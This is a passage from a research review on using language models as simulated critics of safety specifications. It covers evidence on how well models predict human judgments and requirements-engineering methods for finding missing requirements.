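Zietsman chose the errors to test the hypothesis and treats the results as only suggestive. Newer models will also have learned more conventions. But public training data won't include a convention that exists only in one hospital's internal policy, and it often lacks what residents know about their own town. A simulated critic may not account for a dialysis clinic in the hillside district that opens at four in the morning.

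Zietsman proposes writing executable specifications first, checking the code against them automatically, and using AI review only for what they can't cover, such as program structure. This doesn't help much with a simulated critic, which is meant to find faults in the specification itself. The engineers need something outside the specification to compare it with, such as accident records, the law, or the views of the people who will live with the system.

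Supporters can answer that people judge specifications poorly without help. In an example from Lahiri, expert reviewers had rated a specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong". But a program could satisfy it by returning an empty list, as with the specification for sorting a list. Automatic checks exposed this and several other mistakes that the reviewers had missed.

A public system also has many users. The people of a town disagree with each other, and many have never thought about valve schedules. Predicting their answers is still different from asking them. Even a correct prediction that residents would consent does not give the town their consent, and residents can say something unexpected when asked, change their minds after hearing a neighbour, or refuse to answer.

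### Can anyone write rules about harm?

This approach assumes that once people agree on an objection, engineers can turn it into a rule. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that they can do so for the most important dangers, because proofs are about symbols rather than the bodies and minds that can be harmed. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that its logic was free of design errors, which proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

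Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a machine for making DNA could come with a proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder, because it isn't clear what the rule should forbid when a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the biological proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

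Defenders of the framework answer that a rule can forbid a larger, simpler set of outcomes that includes the harmful ones, as the decibel limit does for hearing. To rule out infection by a virus, they propose checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body. They accept that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. The world model can similarly use cautious bounds, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, which can be true and useful without being exact.

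The defenders also concede that their method doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and they recommend it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson, for his part, expects formal methods to keep making cars and drones safer. The remaining disagreement is largely about biology and persuasion. Defenders have sketched an answer for biology, but it covers only infection and not, for example, DNA inserted directly into a person's cells. They have much less of an answer for persuasion. One sceptic asked them how to build a cautious model of human psychology. The framework's usual approach is to allow for every possible behaviour, which would make most useful guarantees impossible to prove.

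This limits where a simulated critic can be useful. People's reactions are most informative about things like dignity, trust and fear, which are the hardest to put into logic. Technical rules, such as the one about memory access, are easier to formalize, but people's reactions to them are less informative. A critic is most useful between these extremes, where a complaint about people's lives corresponds to something engineers can measure, such as water pressure, noise on a ward at night or how long a lift keeps its doors open. It can also help identify objections to cautious rules, since patients might object strongly to losing a gene therapy.

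### Prompting people without replacing them

The arguments so far are compatible with a middle view, in which simulated objections may be a reason to consult real people but never a substitute for doing so. On this view, a lack of simulated objections doesn't justify skipping that consultation, dropping a rule or declaring the specification complete.

There is some evidence that this division of labour, in which the machine chooses the questions and people answer them, works. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and then asks the user whether a possible result is right. For a request to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no because the result shouldn't contain repeats, TiCoder discards the programs that produce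 them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short programming problems, where a user can see at a glance whether an answer is right, which is harder for a resident reading about a valve schedule.

For a safety specification, the middle view also means showing people some of the outcomes that the critic passed. In the water example, the critic passed 173 groups of trajectories, two of which contained holes. If the engineers picked 20 at random and investigated them thoroughly with residents and specialists, they would have about a 22% chance of including at least one of the two. That chance is low, but the check doesn't depend on what the critic can recognise. People should give their own reactions before they see the predicted ones, so that the predictions don't influence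 them.

The main weakness of the middle view is that teams may not keep following it. Predicting residents' reactions takes almost no time or money, while meeting with them is slow. A team whose simulated critic has agreed with the residents five times in a row will be tempted to skip the sixth meeting, and the formal proof would not show that it had. A regulator could require teams to record whom they asked and what those people answered.

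### The facts in dispute

People who accept the middle view can still disagree about whether a simulated critic is worth having. Its value depends mostly on three questions that experiments can answer.

Language models may predict people's reactions poorly, particularly reactions to unfamiliar outcomes and those of groups who write little of the text that models learn from. Engineers who rely on poor predictions will waste people's time with false alarms and overlook complaints they would have heard in a short conversation.

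**Discovery** means that the objections lead to real holes the specification's writers had missed. A model could predict opinions very well and still produce only objections that engineers already know. Trials with simulated stakeholders and tests with planted errors give more direct evidence of discovery than opinion surveys do.

Simulated critics are less useful when they miss the same holes in a specification as each other or as its writers. Two critics that each find 80% of the holes would together miss 4% if their misses were unrelated, but 20% if they always missed the same ones.

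## How well language models predict human judgments

A simulated critic has to predict how people would react to outcomes that few of them have thought about. Most of the evidence concerns easier cases, such as how the average American answers a survey question. A critic should also predict what other people would feel, but researchers more often have a model play a study participant, or ask for the model's own opinion and compare it with people's answers.

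### Average responses in experiments

In a typical survey experiment, groups of people read different messages and then answer the same questions. The effect of a message is the difference between two groups' average answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as similar samples would, and calculated the effects from its answers. Across 476 effects and 105,165 participants, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, making them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

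The 2026 *Nature* version of *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 people. Correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results stayed high for studies that were not yet public at the model's training cutoff, so it can't simply have memorised the results. The correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, but still comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts. The predicted effects were consistently too large.

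A model's predictions can correlate highly with human judgments and still overestimate the size of effects. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect, though each prediction is five times too large. Such a model is good at picking the most persuasive message. A simulated critic with the same fault could rank outcomes correctly, so that engineers read the worst ones first, but still predict outrage over outcomes that people would hardly mind.

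*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The 83% figure makes the 10% in the water example look optimistic, although it isn't a false-alarm rate for a critic.

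Interactions, where an effect is stronger for some people than for others, were harder to predict. Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in that work but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. This matters because a simulated critic often needs to predict whom an outcome would upset.

In Hoq and Weninger's own experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of them, each headline came with an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models then answered in place of each person, using a short description that included the person's political affiliation. In the table, the effect of the label is the share of variation in ratings that the label accounts for. The political gap is the difference in ratings between headlines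 that favour a person's own side and those that favour the other side. The last column compares changes in people's ratings with changes in the model's ratings, across 63 combinations of headline, affiliation and label.

| | Effect of the label | Political gap | Correlation with people's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
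| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | about 0 | 0.72 |

All three models shifted in the same direction as people when the label appeared. But by this measure, Llama's reaction was more than 50 times too strong, and it took no account of political sides. Taken alone, its correlation of 0.72 would look respectable. GPT-5.2 came close to people on everything, but that does not establish that stronger models solve the problem.

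The most recent test, however, suggests that frontier models predict effect sizes poorly. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues had frontier models simulate experiments from psychology and management journals. On 25 effects from eight studies, the models' average error was between 1.25 and 3.90 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large, so the average error was bigger than a large effect.

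Much of this error can come from dividing by too small a standard deviation. Suppose a message moves people's average answer by half a point and their answers have a standard deviation of 2. Cohen's d, the shift divided by the standard deviation, is then 0.25. If the simulated average also moves by half a point but the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, d is 2.5. The model has predicted the average shift exactly but overstated the standardised effect tenfold, because its simulated answers vary too little.

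Ye and colleagues also built a model, Chiron, to correct this. They trained it partly on invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages and spreads of 63 studies. On studies outside that training set, its average error was 0.22, and it predicted the correct direction in 90.5% of 42 comparisons. Human data therefore seems able to fix the faults of general models at least partly. It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond experiments of this type. Predicting a town's reaction to dry hydrants, for example, is very different from predicting the results of a workplace negotiation study.

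### Judgments of reasonableness, harm and loopholes

Some studies come closer to what a critic does. Courts often have to decide whether conduct was reasonable, and people who write specifications face a similar question about outcomes. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco's *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving its own judgment rather than predicting anyone else's.

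Patel and colleagues conclude that the models do fairly well, and on many questions the models' typical answers were close to people's. They also write that no typical answer was wildly different from people's, which seems inconsistent with some of their figures. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the median model answer was 90 days. People's typical answer for how much of its profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features was 15%, compared with 5% for the models. For the wait before a criminal trial, the median was 6 weeks for people and 12 weeks for the models.

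These gaps tend to favour governments and companies, which is a bad bias for a critic because they will commission many of the specifications it examines. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people than to those of other groups.

The best evidence on ratings of harm comes from *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed ratings of far more short stories about AI's effects on society than they could pay people to read. They started with 234 stories about 39 types of impact. Six or seven members of the public had rated each story for severity, plausibility and how many people the harm would affect.

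These people barely agreed with each other: their inter-rater reliability was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If that figure is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same stories, the average of seven ratings has a reliability of only about 0.35 by a standard formula. Even a model that predicted the public's true average perfectly would then have a correlation of about 0.59 with the average of those seven people's ratings. A team that checks a critic against a handful of residents could easily reject a good critic or accept a poor one.

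Barnett and colleagues therefore recruited 109 more people to rate 18 stories, which gave about 36 ratings for each. After they refined the prompts on the larger set, o3-mini reached correlations of 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These results are encouraging, because even a perfect model would reach only about 0.85 if the new raters agreed as little as the earlier ones. But with only 18 stories, the 95% confidence interval for the severity correlation runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.92. The stories also covered only political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism, which are familiar worries about AI.

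The same project shows why a fixed threshold for objections is risky. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave consistently lower ratings than o3-mini, although the models did not differ significantly on how much a policy would reduce the harm. If engineers investigated every outcome with a severity above 3, the number of objections would depend on which model they chose, so comparing outcomes with each other is safer. Barnett and colleagues also used the ratings to steer an automatic search for good policies. This makes the predictions a target, which Dalrymple wants to avoid.

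*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) matches the critic's task most closely, but it is now mainly of historical interest. A loophole satisfies the wording of a request but defeats its purpose, so it is the everyday version of a hole in a specification. In one of the paper's stories, a mother tells her daughter not to call her brother, and the daughter texts him instead. In an earlier experiment, 180 adults rated how upset someone like the mother would be, how much trouble would follow, and how funny she would find it. Murthy and colleagues asked eight models the same questions.

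People expected a loophole to cause less upset than open defiance but more than obedience. GPT-3.5 came closest to this pattern, while some of the other models could not distinguish the three kinds of behaviour at all. People also rated loopholes as funnier than defiance, but none of the models reliably did. In a second task, 52 people and the models tried to invent loopholes. People succeeded in 77.4% of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 59.9%.

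Two of the smaller models judged the amount of trouble fairly well but mostly wrote incoherent or irrelevant answers when they had to invent a loophole. This supports the earlier point that producing candidate outcomes and predicting reactions are separate tasks. The scores don't show how well current models would do, since those are much more capable. The design would still make a good test of a critic if researchers replaced the family stories with specifications.

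### Too little disagreement

The most consistent failure in these studies is that models' answers vary less than people's. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on records of people playing economic games and answering personality questionnaires. For some of the best models, it compared the average and spread of their answers with those of people's answers.

| Model | Spread of answers (people = 1) | Error in the average (in human standard deviations) |
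|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Claude Opus 5 predicted the average human judgment most accurately, but its predictions had the narrowest spread. A team that chose its critic by how well it predicts averages would therefore pick the model that leaves out the most disagreement.

Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on data from psychology experiments, gave answers that varied almost as much as people's. Its developers wrote in 2025 that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Huang and colleagues ranked it second of 20 models at matching the overall distribution of human answers, but 18th at predicting individuals. It answered 37.7% of questions from an economics contest correctly, compared with 95.6% for the best general models.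 A critic needs technical knowledge as well as a realistic range of reactions, because it can't predict alarm about contaminated water unless it knows that leaking pipes can draw in groundwater. Engineers could try using a general model to work out the consequences and a model like Centaur to predict the reactions.

The legal study also found that the models' answers varied little. The models almost always answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give, and at least half of their answers about the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions. The models' answers usually varied less, although they varied more on the detention of immigrants. Patel and colleagues removed extreme values from both the models' and people's answers before comparing them. This makes sense for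 comparing typical views, but someone who thinks a landlord should give two weeks' notice may have a reason that a simulated critic ought to find.

Ye and colleagues attribute the narrow spread to how developers train chat models. The training rewards answers that human raters judge helpful or socially desirable, and pooling many raters' preferences favours the majority.

Describing simulated people in more detail, for example as a parent preparing a bottle at three in the morning rather than "a resident", may make them sound more realistic without improving the predictions. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of detail in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* by starting with only age and gender, then adding education, decision style and background. In a model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between the internal representations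 of different personas fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as the descriptions grew, which suggests that the simulated people became more alike, although this distance is an indirect measure. In a marketing test, customer profiles written by experts also predicted people's responses less accurately (50.7%) than personas with only an age and a gender (61.8%).

A narrow spread in predicted judgments matters less when an outcome is familiar. Most people have lived through roadworks or a planned power cut, and their average reaction is a reasonable guide. An unusual outcome is more likely to seriously harm a few people and barely affect the rest. Specification writers have probably already ruled out whatever would obviously hurt everyone, so the harms they missed will often be unusual ones that fall mainly on a few people.

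### When 5% of people object

Suppose residents rate how upset an outcome would make them from 0 to 10, and the critic objects whenever it predicts an average above 5. Here are two outcomes in the invented water network:

| Outcome | Rate it 1 | Rate it 2 | Rate it 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps hum slightly louder at night | 55% | 45% | 0% | 1.45 |
| Taps and hydrants run dry at night | 95% | 0% | 5% | 1.45 |

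Even if a model predicts both averages perfectly, its predictions don't distinguish these outcomes, and the critic objects to neither. In a town of 10,000 people, the second outcome would put 500 at the top of the anger scale.

A model's predicted average ratings can correlate highly with the real ones even if the model misses the outcomes that infuriate a small minority. Suppose ten of 100 outcomes each infuriate 5% of residents, and a model predicts everyone else's ratings perfectly but leaves out the furious 5%. Its predicted averages are then wrong by at most half a point, and only for those ten outcomes. If the averages vary across outcomes with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the correlation between predicted and real averages is still above 0.99, even though the model has missed all ten outcomes the engineers were looking for.

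Simulating a hundred separate residents should help, because about five of them should be furious. This works only if the simulated ratings vary as much as human ratings do. Suppose they have 60% of the human standard deviation, which is typical of the general models in Huang and colleagues' comparison. The furious group could then shrink from 5% to less than 2%, or it could stay at 5% but give ratings of about 6 instead of 10.

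Engineers can avoid some of these problems by asking the critic which people an outcome would upset most, and why, instead of having it simulate a population. A model that always gives the majority's answer when it plays a resident might still identify an outage at three in the morning as a serious problem for the fire service. But almost any outcome upsets somebody, so the critic also has to assess which objections are serious and how many people share them. Most of these studies measure averages, distributions or individual answers, and a model could score poorly on all of these measures while being good at listing objections.

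### Moral judgments and small changes in wording

Models can also exaggerate majority effects, so that nearly every simulated person chooses the option that most people choose. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites earlier studies that found this tendency and reports a clear case of it from its own experiment. Most of the models in that experiment also settled on an answer that most people reject, which is a worse problem for a simulated critic.

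Hosseini and colleagues had 12 models play participants in an existing study of people. They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. In the study, two patients need the same kidney, and only one has a history of behaviour, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. People rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models averaged 4.43.

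People and models stopped agreeing when they had to decide who gets the kidney. Among people, 67.6% gave it to the patient without the harmful behaviour, and most of the others preferred to decide at random. Models with extended reasoning chose that patient only 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Most model configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every response. Llama 4 Scout almost always picked the patient whom most people favour, but neither pattern reflects the disagreement among people.

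If a hospital's specification let software draw lots between patients, a critic that reasons like most of these models would predict little objection, although two-thirds of people might prefer another rule. If the specification ranked patients by their past behaviour, the same critic might predict outrage that most people wouldn't feel. A test that covered only responsibility would have made the models look almost perfect. Hosseini and colleagues take no position on which policy is right. Their result comes from models playing participants, and a model might do better if someone asked it directly what share of people would choose each option.

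Extended reasoning made most models attribute more responsibility to the patient, which brought their attributions closer to people's. It did not bring their decisions about the kidney any closer, so longer reasoning alone is unlikely to close that gap.

The models' answers also depended on whether the patient could have known about the health risks, a detail that hardly changed people's answers. Among models without extended reasoning, the share of decisions in favour of the other patient fell from 37.4% when the patient had known the risks to 12.6% when the patient had no access to the information.

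*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which a model ignores a detail that people care about. Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 short moral scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the wording. In one, someone cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". They compared ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

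In one pair, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this 2.56 on average, on a scale where positive numbers mean approval. When the person paid off debts before buying food for their children, the average fell to −0.32, but the model's rating rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. People also disagreed more about the second version, with the standard deviation rising from 1.46 to 2.34, while the standard deviation among the model's simulated people fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

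Predicting a person's judgment from the usual reaction to similar sentences probably works for familiar outcomes, but it is most harmful for unusual ones. The description of an outcome that exposes a hole in a specification can be almost identical to the description of a harmless one. For example, "The controller opens the valve after the crew leaves the pipe" describes routine maintenance, but changing "after" to "before" makes it describe a death. Newer models would surely catch this example, but the important detail in a real trajectory may be harder to spot.

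Engineers can test for this with little effort. They can edit a description so that something different happens and check that the predicted reaction changes. They can also rephrase it without changing the events and check that the prediction stays roughly the same. The rephrasing check needs no human ratings, so they can run it on every outcome. If a prediction depends on the phrasing, a person should read the original trajectory.

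### Predicting particular people and groups

Models are weak at predicting what an individual will say. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best model predicted 32.4% of a person's answers to a personality questionnaire when given only demographic details. When models were also given all the person's other answers, the best result was 49.0%. Ye and colleagues found similar limits across 29 kinds of behaviour. Frontier models averaged 39% to 42% accuracy, and Chiron reached 50%.

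Training on human data improves a language model's match with the overall distribution of people's answers more than it improves the model's individual predictions. When Huang and colleagues trained two models this way, the match improved by 46% to 63%, but the individual predictions improved by only 4% to 12%.

Models can predict people's answers much better when given much more information about them. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth and gave the interviews to a model. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, the model gets about 68% right. Toubia and colleagues reached 88% of people's own consistency with 2,058 people and a set of economic experiments.

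A utility could interview a few hundred residents once and then test thousands of outcomes on simulated versions of them. This is probably the most promising way to build a critic for a particular town. But surveys contain mostly ordinary questions, and an interview helps with an unusual outcome only if it covers the relevant part of the person's life. For example, someone may talk for two hours about work and politics without mentioning that they have a dialysis machine at home.

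Predicting which groups disagree is also difficult. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether the groups that differ most in real surveys also differ most when a model simulates them. On the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, the correlation between real and simulated differences was about −0.30 for one large Llama model. For GPT-4o's predictions of which websites people like, it was −0.37. The negative correlations mean that groups that differed more in the surveys tended to differ less in the simulations.

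Demographic groups may be the wrong categories for a critic to use. Barnett and colleagues found no significant differences between their demographic groups in how severely people rated harms from AI. In the water network, objections would depend much more on whether someone has a baby, works for the fire service or lives at the top of the hill. For a familiar event such as a burst pipe, the utility has years of complaints showing which customers suffer. It has no such record for an outcome that has never happened, which is when engineers most need the critic to identify who would suffer.

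### Checking predictions against a small human sample

Hullman and colleagues distinguish several ways of checking a simulation against real people. Many researchers show that a model matches people in some cases and then trust it in similar ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a close match in the tested cases cannot rule out systematic errors in the new ones. This objection is especially serious for a simulated critic, because the human data will mostly cover familiar cases, while most holes in a specification will be in unfamiliar ones.

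Researchers can also use simulations only to decide what to test on people, which is how the middle view would use a critic.

Statistical calibration combines predictions with human answers in a single estimate. In its simplest form:

corrected share = share of simulated residents who object + (share of real residents who object − share the model predicted for those same residents)

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 residents and 10% of them object to night-time cuts. The utility then asks 100 randomly chosen real residents, and 22 object, but the model had predicted that only 12 of the 100 would. The model undercounted by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20%. This method is unbiased even if the model predicts poorly, as long as the real residents are a random sample and the model treats them the same way as the simulated ones.

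With a very large simulated sample and the best possible weighting, a model's predictions multiply the effective number of real respondents by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's predictions for individuals and their actual answers. If r is 0.3, asking 100 people gives as much information as asking 110 would without the model. If r is 0.7, it gives as much as asking 196. Models predict individuals poorly, so the gain will often be closer to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gain may be modest when people's behaviour varies a lot.

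In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) similarly call replacing human participants with simulated ones unreliable. They work out when adding model predictions to human data makes experimental results more precise, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) offers guidelines for doing the same with surveys.

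These methods suit a survey with a few important questions better than an audit with hundreds of outcomes. Asking 100 residents about each of the 200 groups of trajectories in the water example would take 20,000 answers. Asking only about a random selection of groups, as the middle view suggests, would take fewer answers and give an estimate of how often the critic misses objections residents would raise.

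The number of people per outcome still matters. If 5% of residents would object strongly, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 people. Even 59 residents probably won't include a fire officer, so the utility should also seek out people whose work or health depends on the water supply.

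## What requirements engineering has learned about finding missing requirements

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, for whom and under what conditions. Its researchers were looking for missing requirements long before language models could criticize a specification, and some of their methods come with proofs about what they find. More recently, researchers have used language models in place of the users and analysts who normally supply requirements, which is close to what a simulated critic does.

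### Obstacles to a goal

First drafts of requirements usually describe a world in which everything works. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) gives the example of a scientific journal that uses software to manage its reviews. One goal is that every reviewer returns a review within four weeks. Some reviewers won't, and if the designers never considered this, the software will keep waiting.

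An obstacle is a possible condition under which a goal fails. The term covers the hazards that safety engineers study as well as the threats that worry security engineers. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2012), in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, define it in logic. Let G be the goal and Dom the known facts about the system's surroundings. A condition O is an obstacle to G if

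- O and Dom together imply that G fails (O, Dom ⊨ ¬G), and
- O is consistent with Dom (O, Dom ⊭ false).

The second condition is needed because a contradiction implies everything. Without it, "the reviewer replies before the journal sends the request" would be an obstacle to every goal the journal has.

Engineers can identify obstacles to a goal by asking what must be true for the goal to be met, then denying each condition. For a review to arrive on time, the reviewer must have received the request, know the deadline and be able to open the paper. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list the three corresponding obstacles: a lost request, a wrong belief about the deadline, and a file that the reviewer can't process. The lost request fits the definition of an obstacle because, if nobody reviews a paper without receiving the request, losing it implies that the goal fails, and the known facts don't rule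 out losing one.

The engineers then assess how likely and how serious each obstacle is. Suppose that of the 1,000 requests the journal sends each year, 20 get lost, 50 go to reviewers who misremember the deadline, and 5 include a file the reviewer can't open. Misremembering the deadline is the most common problem, but it may only delay a review by a few days. A lost request is worse because nobody is working on the review, and the editor may not find out for a month.

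Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several ways to resolve an obstacle. The journal could weaken the goal to six weeks and adjust everything that depends on it, such as the date by which it promises authors a decision. It could add a goal, such as having reviewers confirm each request within three days. Or it could prevent the obstacle by reassigning a task, for example by having the software rather than the authors convert every paper to a readable format. New goals have their own obstacles, such as a lost confirmation, so the engineers have to repeat the analysis.

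They recommend doing all this before anyone designs the software. By the time programmers write code to handle exceptions, someone has usually decided which tasks the software does and which ones people do, and moving the file conversion from one to the other is hard. The same advice is useful for repairing a safety specification after a predicted complaint. The best response to dry taps may be to have an operator approve every valve closure, and engineers who look only for a new line of logic could miss that.

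### A search that runs until no obstacle is left

Van Lamsweerde and Letier derived obstacles using a formal method that had no software support. Alrajeh and colleagues automated the search for obstacles. In their main example, the goal is that a train stops when the signal is set to stop. The known facts are that a train stops only if the driver responds and the signal is visible.

1. The tool builds a model of every course of events that the known facts allow.
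2. A model checker, which is a program that searches such a model for violations, finds one course of events in which the goal fails and one in which it holds. In the failing one, the signal changes to stop and the driver ignores it.
3. A learning program proposes conditions that are true in the failing case and false in the successful one, such as "the signal is at stop and the driver isn't responding".
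4. An engineer selects the proposed obstacles that are likely and serious, and can add further facts.
5. The tool assumes that the selected obstacles never occur and starts again. This time it might find that fog hides the signal.

In the successful case, the signal has to show "stop" at some point. If it always showed "go", the goal would hold trivially, and the learning program would have nothing useful to compare.

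The search ends when the obstacles O₁ to Oₙ are "domain-complete", meaning that the goal must hold if none of them occurs:

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

When the search stops, the engineers have a proof that the goal can't fail in any other way, provided the facts they supplied are correct. This is a much stronger guarantee than a lack of objections from a simulated critic.

The train example shows why that proviso matters. An unresponsive driver and a hidden signal aren't yet a complete set of obstacles, because the known facts still allow a train to keep moving when the driver responds to a visible signal. Suppose an engineer finds this odd and adds the fact that a train always stops if a responsive driver can see the signal. The search then ends with two obstacles and a proof that there are no others. It misses brake failure because the added fact assumes that the brakes always work.

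Alrajeh and colleagues acknowledge that completeness depends on what people know about the domain, and they recommend collecting more facts during the search. An unexplained failure is a good time to do this. If the engineer had asked a train driver why a train might not stop, the driver would have mentioned brakes or wet leaves on the line, and a language model probably would have too.

Alrajeh and colleagues compared their tool's obstacles with ones that people had derived by hand for a real safety-critical system with a published record of failures. This comparison tests whether the tool can replace a skilled analyst, but it doesn't count obstacles that both the tool and the analysts missed. A later paper by Alrajeh, Lamsweerde and colleagues, *Risk-driven revision of requirements models*, proposes a way to resolve obstacles by automatically revising the affected goals.

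### Goals that conflict

Sometimes each goal is achievable and the trouble is that they can't all be achieved at once. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, use the example of a pump in a mine. When the water is high, the pump should be on at the next moment, to prevent a flood. When there is methane in the air, the pump should be off at the next moment, to prevent an explosion. With h for high water, m for methane, p for a running pump and ○ for "at the next moment", the goals are

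□(h → ○p) and □(m → ○¬p)

Either goal is reasonable alone, but if high water and methane ever occur together, the pump has to be both on and off. The formula for this situation, ◊(h ∧ m), where ◊ means "at some time", is a boundary condition. In general, a condition φ is a boundary condition for a set of goals if

- the goals, the known facts and φ contradict each other;
- the contradiction disappears if any one of the goals is dropped; and
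- φ is more than a restatement of the fact that the goals aren't all met.

The last requirement excludes the useless answer that the goals conflict whenever they conflict.

Zhong and colleagues noticed that boundary conditions for the same system often look alike. For the mine, □(h ∧ m) is also a boundary condition and differs from ◊(h ∧ m) by one symbol. It means that high water and methane are always present together, which is a special case of their occurring together at some time. The researchers' program therefore takes a formula, changes one or two symbols at a time, and checks whether the result is a boundary condition. In almost all of 16 standard cases, it found about ten times as many boundary conditions as two earlier methods did.

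Finding ten times as many conflicts could give engineers ten times as much to read. Zhong and colleagues address this by preferring general conditions such as ◊(h ∧ m), because resolving one of these also resolves its special cases. The test cases are also small, with two goals and three variables in the mine pump and 21 goals and 16 variables in the largest case. The results are counts of the logical conflicts the program finds and don't show how many of them would ever happen in a mine.

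Someone still has to decide which goal to give up. If the mine fills with both water and methane, its operators might accept the flood and evacuate, because an explosion would kill people before they could leave. A simulated critic could predict what miners would think of that choice.

### What people still have to supply

The guarantees of these methods hold only relative to the goals and facts that someone has written down in logic. In the water network, cutting off the hillside district satisfied the only stated goal, so an automated search for obstacles would stop immediately without finding a failure. If someone had also stated the goal that every hydrant must have pressure, the same search would have found the night-time closure, as well as any burst main or pump failure that the world model allows, even if no resident had thought of it.

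Critics and obstacle analysis could therefore work well together. An objection from the critic suggests an unstated goal, and the formal search then finds ways that goal could fail. A complaint about dry taps, for example, could lead the search to a family of failures that the critic would never have mentioned. The combination would still miss gaps unrelated to any stated goal.

Some missing requirements are ones that no member of the public would notice. In *Runtime Fault Detection in Programmed Molecular Systems*, Ellis, Klinge and colleagues (2017) designed a DNA device that monitors another molecular system and raises an alarm when that system stops sending a regular signal. Model checking showed that the alarm could go off at startup, before the monitored system could send its first signal. The researchers added a requirement that the alarm stay off for a while after the device starts.

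They found most of the other obstacles by hand, while trying to prove that the smaller goals together implied the main one. One proof failed because they had ignored the time it takes to detect a signal, so they added a grace period. In this kind of work, trying to write a proof exposes what the requirements left out, and there is no critic whose reaction would be useful to predict.

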